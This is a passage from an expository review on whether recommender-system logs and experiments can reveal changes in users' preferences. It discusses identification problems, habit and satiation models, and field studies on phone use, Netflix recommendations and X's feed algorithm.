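It also requires that other influences on a choice, such as prices, don't respond to the person's earlier choices. That assumption is reasonable for soft drinks, because a shop doesn't reprice cola after one household buys lemonade. A recommender, however, chooses this week's slate based on last week's clicks. Temporary interests are another difficulty. If some users follow a tournament for two weeks and then lose interest, the order of their clicks will matter even if no click influences the next one.

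### Menus matched to tastes

When a recommender shows people what they already like, exposure can appear to have a strong effect on choices in the log even if it has none. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, a preprint from July 2026, gives an example. A food-delivery platform serves a city where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. An expensive new sushi restaurant joins, and everyone ranks it last. The platform shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Of the users who see the new restaurant, 90% order from the old sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of those who don't see it.

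The expensive restaurant changed nobody's choice, but an analyst might conclude that it acts as a decoy and makes the cheaper one look attractive. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, proves that perfectly rational people with fixed preferences could have produced any choice frequencies from any menus. The proof is that every record fits if we assume that everyone who chose item a from menu A likes a best of all, and that the platform showed them menu A for that reason.

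The data still limit what the analyst can believe. In the example, half of all users chose the old sushi restaurant when pizza was available, and the other half chose pizza when the old restaurant was available, so exactly 50% would choose the old restaurant if everyone's menu had only these two. If everyone's menu also had the new restaurant, the old one would get between 45% and 50%, because 5% of users chose it without seeing the new one and might have preferred the new one. So adding the new restaurant can't raise the old one's share, although the raw data suggest a ninefold increase.

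Data from several cities can give exact answers under two further assumptions. The platform must use the same rule everywhere, and the chance that a user gets a menu must depend only on what she would pick from it. In the first city, 5% of all users get the short menu and choose sushi, and 45% get it and choose pizza. Suppose the figures are 8% and 18% in a second city. If sushi lovers get the short menu with probability 1/x and pizza lovers with probability 1/y, then

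0.05x + 0.45y = 1

0.08x + 0.18y = 1,

because the two groups make up the whole of each city. The solution is x = 10 and y = 10/9, so the platform shows the short menu to 10% of sushi lovers and 90% of pizza lovers. It follows that 80% of the second city prefers sushi. In general, the method needs at least as many cities as there are items on the menu, and their tastes have to differ enough.

Wang leaves for future work the case in which menus respond to earlier choices, which is the normal one for a recommender. But there is an encouraging result about it. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, conclude that such menus don't bias estimates of people's preferences if the system starts with menus unrelated to those preferences and the analyst uses all the data collected since then. We can see why by writing the probability of a user's whole log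 as a product over rounds t:

Πₜ P(slateₜ | earlier log) × P(choiceₜ | slateₜ, earlier log, tastes).

The platform's algorithm selects each slate using only the log, so the slate's probability given the log is the same under any tastes the analyst considers. These probabilities therefore don't help the analyst tell which tastes are more plausible. This argument fails if the analyst discards the early rounds, because the first remaining slate depends on the user's tastes through the discarded choices. Even then, simulations by Danaf and colleagues suggest that the bias shrinks as the number of choices per person grows.

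This is consistent with the theorem about menus, because the delivery platform chose its menus using order histories that the analyst didn't have, and the analyst saw only one choice per person. But a complete log is enough only if the analyst also correctly models how users choose, including any effect of earlier slates. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that researchers must account for the influence of recommendations when estimating preferences. And if a platform has never shown sport to a certain kind of user, even a complete log contains no evidence of how they would respond.

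### Random exposure

The most reliable solution is to randomize what users see. For example, a platform could give a random half of its users extra recipe videos for a month, then offer everyone the same slate of one recipe and one match. Randomization makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the extra recipes. Any difference in their choices, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of those recipes.

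The platform has to randomise the recommendations users see throughout the month, because randomising only the final slate shows how people choose now, but not how earlier slates shaped them. The platform also has to track who quits. If the extra recipes drive away the users who like cooking least, the remaining users in that group will like cooking more on average than the original group did, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

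The result is also only an average, so an effect of zero could mean that the recipes changed no one's preferences, or that half of the users came to like them more and the other half came to like them less by the same amount.

### Satiation, discovery or taste change

Suppose the users who got extra recipes now pick the recipe 40% of the time, and the others pick it 60% of the time. In the logit model, the value of the recipe relative to the match is log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4 for the first group and log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 for the second. The extra recipes therefore lowered this relative value by about 0.8.

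The lottery shows that the recipes caused this fall, but the users may have had enough of recipes for now, found them less useful than they expected, or come to care less about cooking. Write the relative value of a recipe as

θ + e − s,

where θ is the user's taste for recipes, e is how much she overestimates them, and s is her satiation. The experiment measures the change in the total, and any of the three terms could account for all of it.

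According to *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), researchers and companies commonly assume that the more often a user returns to an item, the more certain they can be that she likes it. The paper objects that people also become more satiated as they repeat something.

Two more lotteries would help separate the explanations. One would assign each user to be tested either the next day or after a month in which everyone gets the same ordinary feed. The delay gives satiation time to wear off, while users should remember most of what they learned. The other lottery would give some users detailed, accurate information about the recipes before the experiment, leaving them less to discover. Suppose the extra recipes then had the following effects on the relative value of a recipe.

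| | Tested the next day | Tested a month later |
|---|---|---|
| No information beforehand | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Information beforehand | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Waiting a month shrinks the effect by 0.3 in both rows, so we can attribute 0.3 of it to satiation. Information shrinks it by 0.2 in both columns, so we can attribute 0.2 to discovery. The remaining 0.3 would be a change in taste.

This calculation assumes that the three effects are additive, and that a month is long enough for satiation to disappear but too short for tastes to change back. It also assumes that the information leaves users nothing to discover and doesn't change their tastes. This is probably the weakest assumption, because reading about a recipe video is a poor substitute for watching one, and a sample good enough to replace watching is itself exposure that could change tastes. If the information conveyed only half of what users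 would have learned, discovery would account for 0.4 and taste change for only 0.1.

The platform could also keep showing extra recipes to some users and stop showing any to others. If users had learned something about the recipes, they should still know most of it after the recipes are withdrawn. If continued exposure was sustaining a change in taste, that change should fade. Satiation should fade too, so the platform would have to use timing to distinguish it from a change in taste. Recovery within days suggests satiation, and recovery over months suggests a change in taste.

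But some models of satiation and taste change make the same predictions in every such experiment. Suppose each recipe lowers a user's taste for recipes by δ, and her taste then drifts back towards a baseline b:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ(b − uₜ) − δxₜ,

where xₜ is 1 if she watches a recipe and 0 if she doesn't. Now define sₜ = b − uₜ. Substituting this into the equation gives

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)sₜ + δxₜ.

Suppose a user has a constant taste b, and her satiation s increases by δ with each recipe and gradually wears off. Her choices depend on b − s. If another user's taste u really changes and always equals b − s, delaying or withdrawing recommendations can't distinguish the two users. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* shows that ratings can sometimes reveal a user's initial tastes, but only if the rule by which preferences change is already known, so that result can't be used to choose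 between these two descriptions.

### Learning that looks like changing tastes

In their April 2026 preprint, Della Lena and colleagues show that learning about sport can also change how much a user values other things, which makes discovery harder to recognise. Their consumer has fixed tastes, and her enjoyment of an evening is the sum of the values of the things she consumed, plus random noise. She estimates the separate values by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data.

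Suppose she has watched sport, comedy, music and news once each on their own. She has also spent one evening on sport and comedy, one on comedy and music, and one on music and news. She now watches sport alone and enjoys it one unit more than she expected. In the model, her estimates change as follows:

| Genre | Change in estimated value |
|---|---|
| Sport | +0.38 |
| Comedy | −0.15 |
| Music | +0.06 |
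| News | −0.03 |

If she decides that sport is better than she thought, she also revises her opinions of comedy, music and news without watching any of the three again. She gives sport more of the credit for the evening she spent on sport and comedy, so she gives comedy less. She then gives music more of the credit for the evening she spent on comedy and music, and news less for the evening she spent on music and news.

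Stable choices don't show that she has finished learning, either. If she overestimates her enjoyment of sport by 0.2, underestimates her enjoyment of comedy by 0.2 and always gets equal amounts of both, her evenings are on average as enjoyable as she expects, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. Della Lena and colleagues point out that a provider who knew her mistakes could use such combinations to keep selling to her without correcting those mistakes.

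They also prove that she will eventually learn all her tastes only if her experiences keep varying in every direction. With n genres and combinations of a fixed size, the expected total squared error after t evenings is at least

σ²n²/t,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. She reaches this minimum if she tries each genre on its own equally often. With four genres and σ = 1, it is 0.16 after 100 evenings. Combinations that follow the most common pattern in her past consumption slow her learning the most, so an ordinary feed full of popular combinations is a bad place to look for the end of discovery.

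A better test would show users one genre at a time in random order. If they are only learning, their revisions should shrink over time. If their choices still follow the feed after hundreds of evenings, taste change becomes a more likely explanation, though not a certain one. The consumer in this model remembers every evening perfectly, but a user who forgot older evenings would keep revising even with fixed tastes. The preprint assumes that tastes are fixed, so it shows how closely discovery can resemble taste change but not how often it does so in practice.

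Another test comes from economic theory. Someone who is learning about a fixed value and uses her information correctly has already taken into account everything she can foresee, so her estimate may go up or down, but she can't expect it to go up on average. If random exposure to sport raises its estimated value from −0.5 to 0.5 for the average user, then either users had been too pessimistic about sport or something other than learning was involved. Asking users in advance what they expected could help show which.

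### Preferences that respond to behaviour

A more general question is whether choices can ever show that a user's behaviour affects her later preferences. In models of *dynamic random utility*, preferences can change over time in almost any way, but past choices reveal them without influencing them. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, August 2026 preprint) compares these models with a broader class. In the broader class, an observer uses a person's past behaviour to form a probability distribution μ over her hidden preferences, and μ can affect both what she wants now and how her preferences develop.

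Pramanik proves that a model in the broader class is equivalent to dynamic random utility exactly when changing μ never alters how people rank their options or the probabilities of their future preferences. If changing μ alters either, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce all the choice probabilities. The choice probabilities also determine how people rank their options and how their preferences evolve, but not the utility numbers or the equations behind them.

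These results rely on strong assumptions about the data. The menus must be varied enough that any two different distributions of hidden preferences lead to different choices somewhere. The data must also include choice probabilities for cases where μ changes while the true distribution of preferences stays the same. Pramanik notes that μ and the true distribution coincide in any situation that arises within the model, so a platform's log covers only some of the cases that the theorems use.

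With only one fixed series of menus, a log can't rule out dynamic random utility. Whatever a user chose on each date, we can suppose that her preferences ranked that item first on that date and would have done so regardless of her earlier choices. This argument is much like the proof about delivery menus. So the theorems are more useful for working out what an experiment would have to vary than for justifying trust in logs.

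It is also unclear how well Pramanik's model describes a feed. Its example is a financial market in which investors infer the general mood from trading and react to it. A feed user doesn't see the platform's estimate of her tastes, and that estimate can affect her only through what the platform shows her. The same objection applies to Kalimeris and colleagues' model of preference amplification.

### Calm and hooked

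Now suppose experiments have shown the platform how a certain feed changes a user from calm to hooked and how long the change lasts. Each evening she chooses between items A and B. When she is calm, she values them at 1 each and picks A half the time. When she is hooked, she picks A 88% of the time. The table gives two sets of values that fit her behaviour when hooked.

| State | Value of A | Value of B | How often she picks A | Average utility |
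|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Hooked, if she loves A | 2 | 0 | 88% | 1.76 |
| Hooked, if she dislikes B | 0 | −2 | 88% | −0.24 |

The two hooked rows predict the same choices because A is worth 2 more than B in both. If being hooked makes her love A, it raises her average utility from 1 to 1.76, and a platform maximising her utility should hook her. If being hooked instead makes A worth nothing to her and B unpleasant, her average utility falls to −0.24, and the platform should not hook her.

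More generally, her hooked values could be 2 + c for A and c for B. As with the 2 added to everything Alice might do as a cook, her choices between A and B place no limit on c. But her average utility when hooked is 1.76 + c, so hooking her is good for her only if c is greater than −0.76.

This ambiguity also arises outside the example. Pramanik proves that any part of utility shared equally by all options has no effect on choice, even if it varies with the person's state. Dano and colleagues find the same ambiguity in their logit model and deal with it by setting the effect of the previous choice on one option's value to zero. This is harmless for predicting purchases, but we can't use it to determine which state is better for the person.

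The number c is also closely related to the free function v in Cao and colleagues' theorem about fixed utility. With λ = 1, their formula for a user who ignores the future (γ = 0) is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s).

When she is calm, v ≈ 1.69 gives both items a value of 1. When she is hooked, v ≈ 2.13 gives the values 2 and 0, and v ≈ 0.13 gives 0 and −2. Whether the platform should hook her therefore depends on v. The two hooked rows differ by 2 every evening, or 20 over ten evenings. Unlike the extra terms in potential shaping, these differences don't cancel over time.

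Recording how long she takes to choose wouldn't reveal c either. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can reveal the scale of someone's utility as well as their ranking. But in the paper's model, both the choice and its speed depend on the difference between the two options' utilities, and c cancels out of that difference.

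### The option to leave

If leaving the app is worth the same to the user in both states, her departures should reveal the level of her utility, because she can always close the app and should do so more often if she hates being hooked. Suppose leaving is always worth 0. A calm user then leaves 16% of the time, and the two explanations of her hooked behaviour make very different predictions, as the first two rows below show.

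| Hooked value of A | Hooked value of B | Hooked value of leaving | Picks A | Picks B | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 79% | 11% | 11% |

If hooked users leave 11% of the time, the platform can't tell from that rate whether they stay because they love A or because, as in the last row, leaving has become worse. In that row, being hooked has also lowered the value of leaving to −2, perhaps because the user is restless without the app or has let her other hobbies lapse.

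Many models avoid this problem by setting the value of choosing nothing to zero in every state. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly use a constant W for the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. These simplifications are reasonable if a feed changes only how much people like its own items. But if it can also make the rest of their lives more or less enjoyable, fixing this value assumes something the platform needs to find out.

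Measuring utility in money has the same weakness. The platform could pay users to close the app and find out how much they require in each state. If a user requires £1 before she is hooked and £5 afterwards, she may enjoy the app more, or she may find being without it more unpleasant. To compare her utility in the two states, we would also have to assume that a pound is worth the same to her in both.

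### Choosing which state to enter

The platform can learn more from a user's choices if she can decide whether to become hooked. Suppose she is calm and has to choose between two feeds for tomorrow, one that will leave her calm and one that will hook her. If she compares the average utilities in the table using the logit rule, she will choose the hooking feed 68% of the time if being hooked is worth 1.76 to her, and 22% of the time if it is worth −0.24. Her choice now depends on c, so the platform can estimate c from her choices.

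However, she has to forecast correctly. If she expects to love A but will only come to dislike B, she will still choose the hooking feed 68% of the time, and the platform will wrongly conclude that the feed is good for her. Letting her try each state for a week would improve her forecast. But the trial may also change how she judges the two states, and then her later choice won't show what she would have wanted before the trial.

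Surveys could supplement such choices by asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows how these answers can help researchers account for unmeasured differences between people. The method assumes that a person's underlying type stays the same across the scenarios and between the survey and real life. If being hooked changes the standard by which someone judges her evenings, a survey she answered while calm may violate this assumption.

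The platform could partly check whether her standard is stable by offering her the same choice of feeds when she is calm and when she is hooked. If she chooses the hooking feed about 22% of the time in both states, a single value of c fits both sets of choices, and the case for using it is fairly strong. If she chooses it 22% of the time when calm and 68% when hooked, no single value fits. She may be forecasting badly in one of the states, or judging by different standards in each. Better information about the feeds' effects on her could correct a bad forecast, but it wouldn't necessarily reconcile the two standards.

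## What have experiments on real users identified?

Outside researchers can rarely assign some people to a habit-forming feed and others to one that isn't. Instead, they have paid people to use their phones less, shown them misleading ratings, and switched their feed settings. Companies have also run experiments on their own users. Most of these studies identify an effect of exposure, and some also provide evidence about why it occurs. There is much less evidence on whether users end up better off.

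### Paying people to put down their phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, which ran from March to July 2020. Participants installed an app that checked every five seconds which other app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

They held two separate lotteries. In the first, they offered a quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a particular three-week period, and told them about it three weeks in advance. In the second, they let 60% of the participants set daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately.

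In the researchers' model, a person uses the apps for an amount x in each period and carries a stock of habit s from one period to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ).

Her utility in a period is

(η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x.

The price p is what an hour of use costs her, which the bonus raises by $2.50. η is negative, so each extra hour is worth less to her than the last, and ζ makes use more attractive to someone with a stronger habit. φ is the direct effect of the habit on how well off she is, and ξ covers everything else that makes the apps appealing. At the time of use, she also feels a temptation g and acts as if the apps were worth an extra gx to her. She leaves this term out when she plans ahead.

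The bonus isolates different parameters at different times.

| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use | What the effect helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before it starts | Small, possibly zero | How much people allow for future habits |
| Three weeks while it applies | −56 minutes | Response to price (η) |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes | Habit (ρ and ζ) |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes | Habit (ρ and ζ) |

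We can estimate rough habit parameters by hand if we assume people ignore the future completely. Each unit of habit then raises use by k = ζ/(−η). Cutting use by 56 minutes lowers the next period's habit by 56ρ and its use by 19 minutes, so 19 = 56kρ. In the period after that, habit is lower by ρ(56ρ + 19) and use by 12 minutes, so 12 = kρ(56ρ + 19). Solving these equations gives ρ ≈ 0.29 and k ≈ 1.16. About 70% of the habit wears off every three weeks, but the rest strongly affects use.

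Participants predicted fairly accurately how much they would use the apps after the bonus ended. Yet in the three weeks before it started, they cut their use by only 12% of the reduction the model predicts for people who act on such foresight. In Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, a special case of the model, people act fully on this foresight and feel no temptation, so the result is evidence against the theory as an account of phone use.

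The accurate predictions also make discovery a less likely explanation. Someone who finds out during three weeks away from Instagram that she doesn't miss it couldn't have counted on that beforehand, and there is no obvious reason for the effect of learning it to shrink from 19 minutes to 12. The experiment shows that using the apps leads to more use of them, but the tracking app didn't record what people looked at, so we can't tell whether anyone's taste in videos or posts changed.

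The time limits isolate temptation, because a person who always did as she had planned would have no reason to restrict herself. Of the participants who could set limits, 78% chose ones that constrained them and kept them to the end. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Those who had neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent use, which suggests that they foresaw most but not all of their temptation.

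To calculate how much use temptation causes, Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits remove it completely. This is a cautious assumption, because if the limits removed only some of it, the total effect would be larger. Lower use also weakens the habit, which lowers use again. In the simplified version above, the long-run reduction is

22 / [1 − kρ/(1 − ρ)] ≈ 42 minutes a day.

The full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe this as about one-third of social media use.

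The figure depends on a particular demand curve and on volunteers who answered an advertisement early in the pandemic. It also depends on the normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that the user's plan is her real preference and her later urge is a mistake. Someone who thinks people plan too strictly and are right to relax in the evening could accept every measurement and still think the user is worse off for losing the 22 minutes.

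Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. In both treatment groups, people reported less mindless phone use and a smaller gap between their actual and ideal screen time. The bonus group also scored higher on an index of well-being, with clear gains in concentration and avoiding distraction but no statistically significant changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

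Even a perfect version of this experiment would have trouble measuring φ. The term φs adds the same amount to a user's utility whatever she does today, just as the unknown number c did for the hooked user choosing between A and B. A person who looked far enough ahead could reveal φ by building up the habit or avoiding it, but these participants hardly took the future into account when they acted.

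### Recommendations on Netflix

The phone experiment varied how long people spent on their apps but not what the apps recommended. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, by a team mostly at Netflix, studies the recommendations themselves. It fits a model of daily viewing to data from about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 titles.

In the model, the value of a title to a user is the inner product of the user's tastes and the title's features, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. The size of the bonus depends on the title and on how prominently it appears on the homepage. The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway.

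The paper's estimates show how misleading a simple comparison would be. If an average user would watch a certain title on 1 day in 1,000 without a recommendation, the paper's average figures imply roughly these probabilities.

| Viewing days per 1,000 | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | 3 |
| User whom Netflix targets with the title | 16 | 30 |

Comparing targeted users who got the recommendation with average users who didn't would give an estimated effect of 29 extra days. The real effect is 14 days for the users Netflix targets and 2 for the average user. In the paper's breakdown of the 29 days, 51.3% comes from targeted users' greater initial interest in the title, 6.8% from the effect a recommendation has on the average user, and 41.9% from targeted users' stronger-than-average response to it.

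To separate these, the researchers needed some recommendations that didn't depend on taste. Netflix's system provides them because it shows some titles at random to learn about them. The researchers therefore assume that, among users about whom the system has the same information, who gets a particular recommendation is random. This assumption is more believable here than in most studies because the researchers could condition on the same information as the recommender.

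The researchers also checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed certain categories of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. When a title becomes less visible and loses viewers, some of them switch to another title and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of what these viewers would do had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. Fitting the model to part of the experimental data instead gave similar estimates of the recommendation bonuses.

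In simulations with the fitted model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones reduced engagement by 16%. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone reduced it by 12%, and using a standard matrix factorisation reduced it by 4%.

These are effects of exposure on choice. The bonus combines two mechanisms, making viewers aware of a title and hinting that they will like it, and the model doesn't separate them. The model also lets tastes depend on everything a user has watched, so it can predict that a sports film will lead to more sports viewing without specifying whether the film changed her tastes or showed her what they already were. The researchers decline to make precise claims about viewers' welfare because the same choices would have different welfare implications depending on the mechanism behind them.

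### Displayed ratings and reported enjoyment

Recommendations can also affect what people report after watching. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and co-authors describe three laboratory experiments on the ratings that recommenders display. In the first two, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and those who had seen a higher system rating gave higher ratings themselves. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was. In the third experiment, it grew roughly in proportion to how much the displayed rating was distorted.

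Because the researchers controlled the displayed ratings, they could identify the effect of a rating on reported preference. The mechanism is less clear. A high rating may have made the programme more enjoyable, or it may have given unsure viewers a number to base their own rating on. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the effect lasted, because they collected ratings straight after viewing.

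Under either possibility, a recommender that learns from ratings will overestimate the accuracy of its predictions. Suppose a programme is worth 3 stars to a viewer, the system predicts 4, and her rating moves toward the prediction by 0.3 stars for each star of error. She reports 3.3, so the measured error is 0.7 stars when the true error is 1.

### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

The largest experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies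 on Meta's platforms found that most users saw plenty of content from like-minded sources, but that this had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

Feeds may change political opinions even if an experiment that turns off the algorithm finds no effect. Nearly everyone in such an experiment has already spent years with the algorithm. If it changed their opinions early on and the change lasted, turning it off would have no effect.

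Gauthier and colleagues could test this on X because in 2023 some of its users had chosen the chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of these, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. The table gives the effects of switching feeds, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
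|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Seeing the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off are. The group that could turn it off was three times as large, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. Neither change significantly affected life satisfaction, so the algorithm increased engagement without measurably improving well-being.

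The posts users saw help explain the change in their views. Some participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers compare the first 100 posts they would get in the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up about 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one. Between the same two feeds, news organisations' share of posts fell from 27% to 11%, and political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%.

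Users who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, their *chronological* feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. Users who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see much of the same material.

The list of accounts is part of the user's external state, stored on the platform's servers and readable by anyone with access. A feed can therefore have lasting effects through the list without permanently changing anything in the user's mind, which matters for models of preference change. To measure how much of the effect comes from the list, a platform could turn the algorithm off for two random groups and restore the original list for one of them. The measured outcomes are also opinions about public affairs, which may change because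 people have heard new claims, true or false, so they are not direct evidence of a change in taste.

Another possible explanation for the difference between switching on and switching off is that people who chose the chronological feed respond differently to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, and the pattern remained. They acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

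### How much a short trial can miss

In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), study co-author Philine Widmer agrees that the effects on X were small by the usual conventions, but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would grow to about 0.9 after a year if opinions kept moving at the same pace, but would stay at 0.12 if they had settled by the seventh week. The experiment doesn't show which of these would happen, or whether the shift would fade.

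The null result for partisanship has a similar limit. Party loyalties are harder to change than views on current events, so seven weeks may be too short to move them. The result still rules out the large, rapid effects that popular accounts of social media sometimes describe.

Targeted changes to a feed can have an effect where switching feeds doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how participants felt about the other party, which shows that a feed can alter such feelings, but not that X's own ranking does.

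In experiments where people leave a platform, they also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020 it reduced reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings fit the idea that followed accounts sustain a feed's influence, but people who leave also lose contact with friends and gain free time, so we can't attribute the effects to recommendations alone.

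Experiments that change only the participants' feeds don't measure the effect of changing everyone's feed at once, because the participants' friends and the people whose posts they see carry on as before. If an algorithm encourages activists to post more, users in both the treatment and control groups will see the extra posts, so comparing the groups won't reveal this effect.

### Asking users what they want

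If clicks are a poor guide to utility, a platform could ask users directly. Milli and colleagues did this in their audit of Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them. Survey answers are informative if people judge an item by the standard that matters for their utility but don't follow that standard when they click. This is plausible for someone who clicks on an insult and regrets it.

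The assumption is much weaker when the recommender can change the standard. If a feed has turned Alice into a sports fan, she will truthfully answer that she wants more sport. The survey can show which sports clips waste her time, but not whether becoming a fan was good for her. A further worry is that in the experiments on displayed ratings, the system influenced the answers directly.

People's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when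 the choice involved many trade-offs.

That alone isn't evidence that preferences changed. In the logit model, someone with fixed values chooses the worse of two options 10% of the time if the options' values differ by log 9 ≈ 2.2. But if values are fixed and noise is constant, models fitted to two sessions should agree equally well however far apart the sessions were. Instead, they agreed less when more time had passed. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but unlikely to be due to chance.

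The researchers also found that people changed in different ways. Those who gave consistent answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. In a group of 153 people, both the answers and the models fitted to them were unstable, and people kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic. One type of AI model trained on people's individual choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

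How an AI system should respond to these changes depends on their cause. Someone who starts to consider only life expectancy may have worked out what she thinks matters most, or she may be tired of reading about kidney patients. The system should probably follow her later answers in the first case and her earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell the cause from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

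The study doesn't show that repeated questioning caused the changes, because it had no comparison group that answered only at the start and end. If questioning does change people's answers, a platform that surveys its users every week is altering what it wants to measure. The results also may not apply to choosing videos, because people have usually had far less practice at allocating kidneys and may be less sure what they think.

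### Counting return visits

A platform might also learn about utility from whether people come back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues use the same distinction as Kleinberg and colleagues between an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. They assume that an impulsive session makes a user likely to return soon, while a useful session makes her more likely to return for a long time afterward.

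They model her visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each visit raises the rate of later visits and the increase then fades. At time t, the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))],

where the sum runs over earlier visits, t′ is the time of each one, and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are how many later visits a session directly triggers, on average, through system 1 and system 2. They depend on how well the session's items match two separate lists of her tastes, one for moreishness and one for utility. The decay rates satisfy β₁ > β₂, so the impulsive effect fades faster.

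Suppose β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. A session of gossip has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a session of good cooking advice has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half a visit in total, so counting visits can't distinguish them. But a day later, the gossip adds about 0.12 visits per day to the rate and the advice adds 0.06. After a week, the gossip adds 0.005 and the advice 0.020.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, the two effects are uniquely identifiable under certain conditions and maximum likelihood can recover them. Their experiments use synthetic data generated by the model, so they show that the method works on users who fit its assumptions. It is still an open question whether real users fit them.

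The timing of visits can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but it can't show that the slow one is utility. That interpretation assumes that people get bored with content that is merely moreish. The phone experiment gives a reason to doubt this assumption. A three-week bonus was still reducing use up to six weeks after it ended, and Allcott and colleagues attribute this to habit, which also makes people return for a long time. Agarwal and colleagues say their model leaves out long-term addictive behaviour.

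This omission matters more once the platform acts on the estimates. If some content builds a lasting habit without benefiting the user, the method will classify its slow effect as utility, and the recommender will show her more of it. Return visits are a better signal than clicks only while the platform can't make returning a habit. An independent measure, such as whether people choose to limit their own visits, could help detect the error.

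### Inferring mental rewards

*MTRec* tries to infer satisfaction from clicks and skips by assuming that users maximise a private "mental reward". It treats this reward as random, because the same video can please someone one day and annoy her another, and estimates the reward's full distribution instead of a single number.

The paper acknowledges that it can check its estimates only indirectly, because it has no true mental rewards to compare them with. In data from Amazon book reviews, the estimated reward declines over a user's first ten steps, which the paper attributes to tiredness. Many actions that users took also have low estimated rewards, which the paper interprets as a mismatch between behaviour and real preference. Errors in the estimates could equally explain both patterns. Adding the estimated rewards to a recommender's training also raised its click rate in a simulated shop,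 from 54% to 68% with one learning algorithm, but clicks are the signal the method was meant to improve on.

The more basic problem, which Cao and colleagues described, is that clicks leave the value function v undetermined. The method still produces a single answer because its objective penalises large rewards as well as measuring how well the rewards explain users' actions. Changing v doesn't affect how well the rewards explain those actions, so the penalty alone determines v. The researchers chose this penalty because it makes the optimisation easier and keeps the rewards bounded.

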